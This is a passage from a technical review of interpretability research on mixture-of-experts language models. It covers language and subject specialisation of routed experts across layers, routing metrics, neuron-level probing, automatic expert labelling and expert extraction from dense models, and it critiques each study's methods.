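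In the last layers of both models, the router also sent Hebrew tokens to a much narrower set of experts than English tokens. The team measured this with the entropy of expert use, which would be 7 bits if the router used all 128 experts equally. Through most of Qwen3's layers, the entropy was between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, equivalent to using 32 to 45 experts equally. It then dropped sharply near the output for both Hebrew and Japanese.

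After further training, the average number of shared positions in Qwen3 rose from 56 to 87. The average doesn't show that part of the drop for Hebrew remained in the last layers, the only place where the old pattern partly survived. In Nemotron, the drop largely disappeared. The two models also differ in training data and routing, so Nemotron's Mamba-2 layers may not explain the different results.

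### Mathematics in the middle, images at both ends

Xu and colleagues studied subject experts and image experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a Qwen3 model that accepts images. They wanted to explain why the model sometimes reads a mathematics problem correctly from an image but fails to solve it, yet solves the same problem when it is given as text.

The Gini coefficient, which is high when a layer relies on few experts, was lower in early layers than in middle and final ones. The team also compared routing on different kinds of data to find out which inputs the experts handled.

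For mathematics, they compared GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, using a cut-off of 0.3 for the difference in an expert's share of tokens. For images, they turned the Alpaca text into pictures and compared each picture with its original text, using a lower cut-off of 0.2.

Mathematics experts lay mostly in layers 6 to 42 and visual experts in the early and final layers, with few experts belonging to both groups. These "middle" layers make up 37 of the model's 48, so 77% of experts would lie there even if they were spread evenly through the network. The finding mainly shows that the first six and last five layers have few mathematics experts, and it gives little information about where in the middle layers they are most common.

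A separate experiment suggests that the middle layers represent images and text in a common form. The researchers gave the model a picture of a digit followed by text such as "+ 2 =". They then subtracted the text vector for that digit from the image's internal vectors and added the text vector for another digit. In layers 8 to 42, this changed the answer to match the new digit in more than 90% of cases. It worked much less often in the early and final layers.

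Xu and colleagues therefore suspected that image inputs lead the router away from the mathematics experts. They compared routing for text and image versions of the same 500 problems and found the largest differences in early and late layers, as expected from the visual experts. But routing for three image versions of increasing visual complexity differed mainly in the middle layers. Accuracy was 92.8% for text and 89.0%, 88.2% and 87.4% for the images, and it fell as middle-layer routing moved further from the text pattern. This correlation is only suggestive because it rests on three image versions.

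The intervention is a stronger test. The team raised the mathematics experts' router scores by a fraction of the standard deviation of all scores in the layer, which makes the router more likely to choose them without forcing it to. For other subjects, they found experts from matching text in the same way. As a control, they raised the scores of the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer. They tested two further models, Kimi-VL and Llama 4 Scout, and averaged accuracy over six visual tests:

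| Model | Layers changed | No change | Random experts | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 0–20 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 6–42 | 59.2% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8–40 | 47.9% | 47.1% | 49.1% |

The gains are modest but appear in all three models, each averaged over 16 runs. But the random control is weaker than it looks, because subject experts already run often on these problems. Raising their scores therefore changes routing less than raising the scores of experts that the router would normally ignore. Experts that run as often on these problems, but no more often in mathematics than elsewhere, would be a better control.

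The best layers to change also differed between models. In Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout, changing only the middle layers worked best. Adding the early layers reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 59.8% in Qwen3-VL and from 49.1% to 46.9% in Llama 4 Scout. In Kimi-VL, including the early layers raised accuracy from 29.8% to 31.0%, and the team reports that this model's subject experts appear earlier. Mathematics experts are therefore sometimes present in the first layers.

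### Do subject experts exist?

Xu and colleagues note that the experts in an older model, OpenMoE, did not specialise much by subject, and they attribute this to how its training balanced the load across experts. Like the Mixtral result, this suggests that subject specialisation depends on how a model is trained and on its size.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, disagree with Jiang and colleagues about Mixtral. They compared Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE (an older Qwen model with 60 routed experts per layer) on three "domains": emotions in television dialogue, exam questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K. In all three models, a minority of experts showed domain preferences, which were clearest in Mixtral.

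The two results on Mixtral can both be true. Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary documents about different subjects, while Hu and colleagues compared tasks that also differ in form. A line of dialogue, a multiple-choice question and a word problem full of numbers look different even when they are about the same subject. The experts that Hu and colleagues found could be responding to these differences in form, much as Mixtral's router responds to indentation.

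Their score is also a weak test of preference. It multiplies the share of a domain's tokens that an expert receives by a measure of the router's certainty, 1 − H, where H is the average of −p log p and p is the expert's weight among those chosen. With natural logarithms, −p log p is never above 0.37, so the certainty term lies between 0.63 and 1. The score therefore depends mostly on the expert's share of tokens, and an expert that receives a large share in every domain scores highly in all of them. In interpreting its plot, the paper also treats Mixtral's low-scoring experts as the specialised ones, although a high score is supposed to indicate specialisation.

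Multiplying the domain experts' router scores by 0.8 lowered accuracy on the emotion task from 51% to 43% in Mixtral and from 61% to 56% in DeepSeek-MoE. Multiplying the scores by 1.2 raised DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy to 62%. This shows that the experts are useful for the task, but weakening any frequently used expert could reduce accuracy similarly.

Hu and colleagues also looked for "driver experts", for which a small change in router score has a large effect on the model's output. In all three models, the share of tokens sent to them rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle, fell, and rose again towards the output. An expert can influence the output on every subject, so this pattern shows where routing affects the output, not necessarily where subject experts lie.

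The better evidence for subject experts comes from Xu and colleagues, who showed that the choice of reference text matters. Promoting experts found with the text version of MathVerse, a test with many geometry problems, raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the image version by 1.9 points. Promoting experts found with GSM8K's arithmetic problems raised it by only 0.3 points and lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 1.0 point. If the experts responded only to numbers or to the style of a mathematics problem, the two sets should have worked about equally well. These experts seem to specialise in something narrower than mathematics, but separating subject from form would still require comparing arithmetic with non-mathematical text that contains as many numerals.

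### Making routing counts comparable

All of these results depend on how researchers turn router choices into a number. Suppose a layer runs 8 of 128 experts, and one expert runs on 30% of Swahili tokens and 10% of tokens in each of nine other languages. The test text contains 9,000 English tokens and 1,000 Swahili tokens. Here is how the same expert looks under different rules:

| Rule | Result for this expert | Specialised in Swahili? |
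|---|---|---|
| Raw number of tokens | 900 English, 300 Swahili | No, it looks English |
| Hebrew-English index, applied to Swahili and English, above 0.1 | 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 | Yes |
| Part of summed shares above 0.4, two languages | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 | Yes |
| Part of summed shares above 0.4, ten languages | 0.30/1.20 = 0.25 | No |
| Difference in shares above 0.3 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | No |

The raw count is misleading because there is nine times as much English text. Dividing by the number of tokens in each language fixes this, and every study of language or images described here does so. But dividing doesn't correct for some words being much more common than others within a language. If "the" made up 5% of English tokens, an expert that handled only "the" would run on 5% of English tokens and no French ones, so it would look like an English expert. Comparing routing without the most frequent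 tokens would show how many language experts are like this.

A relative measure can also exaggerate differences in experts that rarely run. If the router gives an expert an average probability of 0.001 on Hebrew and 0.0005 on English, its index is 0.33, well above the cut-off of 0.1. Chen and colleagues avoid most such cases by considering only the 15 busiest experts for each language. That number would have to change with the model, since 15 is 12% of the experts in a Qwen3 layer but more than a Mixtral layer contains. A difference of 0.3 also depends on the model, as it is nearly five times the even share in Qwen3 but only slightly more than the even share in Mixtral. Reporting each share as a multiple of the even share would make models easier to compare, as long as one also gives the largest possible multiple.

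The load-balancing penalty used in training affects common and rare languages differently. Suppose Hebrew makes up 0.1% of the training text and the router sends all of it to the same eight experts in a layer of 128. If all other text is spread evenly, the share of tokens that each of these experts receives rises only from 6.25% to 6.34%, and the penalty barely changes. If English makes up half of the text, sending all of it to eight experts would give each of them at least 50% of all tokens, which the penalty would strongly discourage. The narrow routing of Hebrew near the output may therefore partly reflect weak pressure to spread it out. Bar Joseph and colleagues instead attribute it to the limited variety of Hebrew text in the models' training data. Under either explanation, a larger share of Hebrew in training should help, as it did.

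The strength of the penalty mattered in that further training too. Bar Joseph and colleagues tried three values and used 0.002, because routing stayed closer to the original pattern with no penalty and training became unstable at the common value of 0.02. Some of the shift towards shared experts may therefore come from the penalty as well as from the Hebrew text. Experts can divide up by subject if the penalty is computed over a large mixture of texts, but not if each small batch has to use all experts evenly and a batch contains only mathematics.

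Some layers have no router. Dai and colleagues left the first layer of their 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model dense because the load across experts was slow to balance there. Counting routed experts therefore cannot reveal language-specific processing in that layer, even if many of its neurons respond to one language. Nemotron's 23 MoE layers are spread among 29 layers of other kinds, so its profile should be plotted by each layer's position in the whole network.

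## What experts and the neurons inside them do at different depths

Routing frequencies show which tokens reach an expert, but not what its neurons do with them. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside routed experts separate concepts more cleanly than neurons in dense models. They also had a language model describe what whole experts do. The descriptions progress loosely from parts of words near the input to formatting near the output, with many exceptions.

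### k-sparse probing

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues expected neurons in MoE models to be less polysemantic, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. They compared six dense models with six MoE models, which ranged from Mixtral (2 of 8 experts per token) to Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128).

Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from the values of only k neurons. The 58 concepts were mostly properties of single tokens, such as being a verb, part of a LaTeX fraction or a comment in program code. For each concept, the team took these steps:

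1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which fit the concept.
2. In an MoE model, keep only the tokens that the router sent to the expert under test.
3. Compare each neuron's average value on the two kinds of token, and pick the k neurons with the largest differences in either direction.
4. Train a logistic regression on those k values with three quarters of the tokens, and score it on the rest.
5. Repeat this for every layer, every expert and seven values of k from 1 to 64, and keep the best layer for each concept and k.

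Here are three invented neurons and the concept "consists of digits":

| | Average on digits | Average on other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With k = 1, the classifier uses only neuron 1. With k = 2, it also uses neuron 2, whose value decreases on digits. Neuron 2 would have a low AP, but the classifier can give it a negative weight.

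The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If one neuron scores almost as high as 64, the concept has its own detector neuron. This was often true of the MoE models, while the dense models scored much lower with one neuron and partly caught up as the number of neurons, k, rose. OLMoE-1B-7B also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which has the least sparse routing of the six, scored lower than sparser models such as Qwen3. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

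The comparison favours MoE models in two ways, however. First, their best score is chosen from more classifiers. OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward layers, so the team kept the best of 32 classifiers for each concept and k, whereas OLMoE has 1,024 routed experts and Qwen3 has 6,144. The best of a thousand or more noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 32. Second, the MoE scores are noisier because each expert receives only some of the tokens. If the router spreads tokens evenly, only about 310 of the 5,000 reach any one Qwen3 expert, which leaves fewer than 80 for the test.

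The other is the filter in step 2, which can upset the balance between the two kinds of token. A classifier that labels every token a digit has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, but 0.95 if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are digits. The description of the method doesn't include any rebalancing after the filter. Both effects should be stronger in models with many small experts, so they could also produce some of the trend with sparsity. One could test this by scoring a dense model's neurons on only the tokens that one OLMoE expert received.

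A neuron with a high score at k = 1 may still respond to more than one concept. For example, it may detect digits perfectly among the tokens its expert receives and also detect something unrelated. The result is therefore better evidence that experts contain accurate single-neuron detectors than that each of these neurons has only one function. Because the team kept only the best layer for each concept, the scores also don't show how the number of detectors changes with depth.

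### Automatic labels for whole experts

To find out what an expert does, Herbst and colleagues looked for text on which it changes the residual stream most. They measured the change as the length of the expert's output vector times its router weight, because an expert can run on a token and still add almost nothing. From two million tokens of the Pile, they took the 40 snippets where this measure peaked highest for each expert. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of these snippets, along with the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and it wrote a one-sentence label.

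A second copy of Gemini then classified 20 snippets by whether they fitted the label. Ten were other snippets from the top 40, and ten were snippets on which other experts in the layer were active. The team tested all 1,088 routed experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3's had the highest average.

Some low scores came from bad labels rather than incoherent experts. One OLMoE expert makes verbs more likely after words such as "to" and "can". Its label mentioned only verbs of achievement, because a few of the 20 snippets contained words like "defeat" and "prevail". Gemini therefore accepted only one of the ten correct snippets, which gave an F1 of 0.18.

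The labels describe an expert's strongest effects, which may not be typical of what it does. If routing were even, an OLMoE expert would process 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label is based on 20 snippets. Sampling snippets at random from everything the expert processes would show how often the label applies.

The team also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences that Gemini wrote from the experts' labels. For an expert labelled as predicting role-playing game terms, one sentence was "To calculate the melee damage, add your Strength", and the word to predict was "modifier". The team then ranked the layer's 64 experts by how much each directly contributed to the target word's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked in the top eight.

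A place in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so any expert that runs and raises the word's score even slightly is in the top eight. The comparison with sentences written for other experts is more useful. The router did not choose the expert on 80% of those sentences, so the labels do help predict when an expert will run. The team did not switch any experts off in this test, so it doesn't show whether the model needs them to predict the word.

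### Word forms, syntax, subjects and formatting

Herbst and colleagues group the labels into four roles, which they place in a loose order by depth. Early experts handle word forms, middle ones syntax, deeper ones subject knowledge and the last ones formatting. They give one main example of each:

| Role | Model and layer | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms | OLMoE, 2nd of 16 | Continues chemical and biological terms, as after "-amine" in "glutamine" |
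| Syntax | ERNIE, 16th of 28 | Responds to "and" or "or" and promotes likely continuations |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE, 5th of 16 | Promotes words such as "patents" and "inventor" in legal text |
| Formatting | OLMoE, 16th of 16 | Closes brackets in LaTeX formulas |

The subject example doesn't fit the order because it is in the first third of its model, proportionally earlier than the syntax example. Two of the team's other subject experts fit better. The role-playing expert is in OLMoE's 15th layer, and an expert for Iran's provinces and districts is in the 45th of Qwen3's 48 layers.

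The full list of labels for ERNIE supports the first half of this order. In the fifth layer, more than a third of the 64 labels mention fragments of words. In the 16th layer, few do, and many mention conjunctions, prepositions or auxiliary verbs instead. But labels for punctuation and formatting occur in both of these layers and in the 26th. Word fragments also return in the 26th layer, where one expert responds to words that begin with "ag" or "mag" and another to the letter "j". These late experts seem to help choose the next piece of a word, while the early ones respond to fragments already in the input.

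Some of the change in the labels may come from the method. The team gave Gemini the tokens that each expert promotes, which they obtained with the logit lens, and they note that the lens works poorly in early layers. Many labels in ERNIE's 26th layer start with "Predicts", but almost none in the fifth do, perhaps because the lens produced no readable predictions there.

To measure specialisation without labels, the team sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of similar tokens. They then compared how an expert's tokens were distributed over these groups with the average for its layer. The score is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. They computed it both for the tokens that the router sends to the expert (input) and for those that the expert promotes (output):

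| OLMoE expert | Input, 10 groups | Input, 5,000 groups | Output, 10 groups | Output, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and African names (10th layer) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |
| Role-playing games (15th layer) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| LaTeX brackets (16th layer) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |

Across the model, input scores peaked early, then peaked higher in the middle layers. Output scores rose sharply in the late layers, and the rise was largest with 5,000 groups. Router counts alone would therefore miss much of the specialisation in late layers. For example, the role-playing expert runs mostly on common words such as "and" and "of".

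The higher scores with 5,000 groups don't establish Herbst and colleagues' conclusion that late experts perform narrow tasks and are not specialists in broad subjects. Splitting a group into smaller ones can raise the score but never lower it, so almost any expert should score higher with more groups. The ten largest groups are also not necessarily subjects. The only one the paper describes consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl", and groups such as economic terms appear only when there are 1,000 groups. An expert for all of economics would therefore score low with ten groups and higher with 1,000, the pattern the team takes as evidence against subject experts.

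### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for subject specialisation in neurons rather than in whole experts. An expert may serve several subjects but use different neurons for each. Their nine groups of text covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All except code came in two formats, free text and multiple-choice questions.

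Their score for a neuron measures how much it adds to the residual stream:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (p × a)²) × w

where p is the expert's router weight on a token, a is the neuron's value and w is the length of the vector that the neuron writes when its value is 1. Suppose a neuron with w = 2 has values of 3 and 4 on two tokens, and the router weight is 0.5 both times. The weighted values are 1.5 and 2, so the importance is √(2.25 + 4) × 2 = 5.

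To measure specialisation, the team selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group and compared the sets. They also repeated the selection on a second sample of documents from the same group. The table shows overlaps, the share of selected neurons in the tenth of experts that hold the most, and the result of a routing test described below:

| Model | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups | In top tenth of experts | Extra routing to own group |
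|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 67% | 26 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 74% | 21 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 69% | 20 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74% | 24% | 64% | 14 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 42% | 4 points |

Random sets of neurons would overlap by about 6%. The two samples' use of the same experts explains only part of the high overlap within a group. If each expert kept its number of selected neurons but they were chosen at random, the overlap in Qwen3 would be 38%, compared with the 66% that Zhou and colleagues found. The neurons for a domain are thus concentrated in a few experts and are largely the same each time.

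These experts are not reserved for one domain. Between 28% and 40% of the selected neurons were exclusive, meaning they belonged to only one group. Zhou and colleagues called an expert "enriched" for a group if that group accounted for a significantly larger share of the expert's exclusive neurons than of the layer's. Enriched experts were 13–23% of all experts and held 66–83% of the exclusive neurons. On new documents, enriched experts received a larger share of the routing for their own group than for the others (last column of the table).

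The score itself creates part of this link with routing, because an expert that processes more medical tokens accumulates more importance on medical text. When the team divided the score by the number of tokens, the extra routing fell to 2–15 points. Overlap within groups was still 27–40 points higher than overlap between groups, so the difference between domains doesn't come only from how often experts run.

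Vocabulary also explains some of the pattern. The team repeated the measurement on only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample. In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups doubled to 48%, but the overlap within a group also rose, to 86%. The same token therefore involves partly different neurons in a medical text and in code.

The format of the text affected which neurons were selected almost as much as its subject did. Averaged over models and selection rates, the neuron sets for free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject overlapped by only 35%, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Some neurons that seem specific to medicine may therefore be responding to answer options. Within a single format, the difference between subjects was still 40 to 58 percentage points.

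In Qwen3, setting the 10% of neurons that scored highest for multiple-choice chat questions to zero lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, from 70% to 49%. Each question has two options, so 49% is about the level of guessing. Accuracy was 72% when the same number of low-scoring neurons were removed instead. This shows that the model needs the high-scoring neurons for the test, but not that it needs them only for that kind of text.

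A pruning experiment is more informative about specificity. The team removed half of Qwen3's routed neurons and used eleven groups of text to choose which ones to keep. The pruned model solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the team used only the five free-text groups to choose, the model solved 63%. Both versions kept the same number of neurons, so the difference came from which neurons were kept.

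The method finds domain neurons at every depth. The six models have 214 MoE layers, and in all 1,926 combinations of a layer and a text group, the two samples shared more neurons than expected from the experts' counts alone. But the method can't show where domain neurons are most common, because it selects the same percentage in every layer. The main results are averages over layers. In the first layers, domain neurons could largely be detectors for words that are common in one domain. Ruling this out would require breaking down the test with shared tokens by layer.

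### Experts extracted from dense models

Researchers can also divide a dense model's feed-forward neurons into groups after training. In an early study of models that are now old, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared the encoder of T5, a dense model, with that of Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts in every other layer. They grouped T5 neurons with related activity into 16 "experts" per layer, without changing the model itself.

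They scored every neuron by AP on 576 tests. Most tests involved separating two senses of a word, 39 involved true and false facts of one kind, and eight were language tasks such as judging sentiment. The best AP in each layer varied little with depth for word senses and facts but rose with depth for the language tasks. By contrast, the first blocks of GPT-2 and RoBERTa had few detectors for homograph concepts.

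Neurons with a high AP for the same kind of test were concentrated in certain experts in both Switch Transformer and T5. Disturbing the 3% of experts most closely linked to a function brought performance close to guessing, while disturbing the same number of neurons chosen individually for their AP did less damage. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the experts are functional units.

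They also found that the functions of experts stabilised after about 15% of training, but those of neurons only after about 75%. Zhou and colleagues report a similar pattern for OLMoE, where the rank correlation of importance between neighbouring pre-training checkpoints was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. However, both studies combine the scores of many neurons to get an expert's score, and random changes in single neurons partly cancel out in a sum or average. Experts would therefore look more stable even if training did not settle their functions first. Comparing experts with random groups of neurons of the same size would show how much of the difference this cancelling explains.

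In *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) used the data to set the number of experts they extracted from DeiT, a family of image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. In each layer, they ran a clustering algorithm to find groups of patches with similar activity in the feed-forward neurons. They built an expert for each cluster from the neurons whose values varied most within it. If the algorithm found no clusters, they left the layer whole, assuming that it processes general features.

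In the largest of the three models, this reduced computation by 36% and the number of parameters by 32%. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 68.5% at first and recovered to 80.1% after further training. The extracted experts were more specialised near the output. In layer 6, patches from pictures of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs were spread fairly evenly over the experts, while in layer 11 each class relied on a few of them.

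### Do groups and single detectors measure the same thing?

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the two measures are related, since neurons with a high AP for one function tended to be in the same experts. But they scored each expert by the average AP of its neurons, so an expert can contain a perfect detector and still score close to chance. If one of an expert's 100 neurons has an AP of 1 and the others are at a chance level of 0.5, the average is 0.505.

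A group of neurons can also detect a concept that none of them detects well alone. Suppose each of nine neurons ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one 76% of the time. If their values follow bell curves and their errors are independent, their average ranks the pair correctly 98% of the time. If their values always rise and fall together, averaging doesn't help. A tight cluster of co-active neurons may therefore carry little more information than one of its members.

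Berisha and colleagues' method differs from AP even more. A neuron with a value of 5 on every goldfish patch and 0 on all others has an AP of 1 for goldfish, but the method would leave it out of a goldfish expert because its value doesn't vary within a cluster of goldfish patches. A goldfish expert would be unlikely to form anyway, because a cluster needed at least 0.6% of the sampled patches, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the pictures. The clusters must mostly reflect something broader, such as animals, textures or backgrounds.

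A layer without clusters could therefore still contain many excellent detectors for narrow concepts. Clustering would miss neurons like the strong early units in GPT-2 and Pythia, which may mostly detect single words. Clusters are probably more like Pythia's weak expert units, many of which respond to whole categories and lie in deep layers. Grouping the neurons in each Pythia layer by co-activity would test this. If the idea is right, units with an AP between 0.5 and 0.9 should be concentrated in a few groups, and those above 0.9 should be more scattered.
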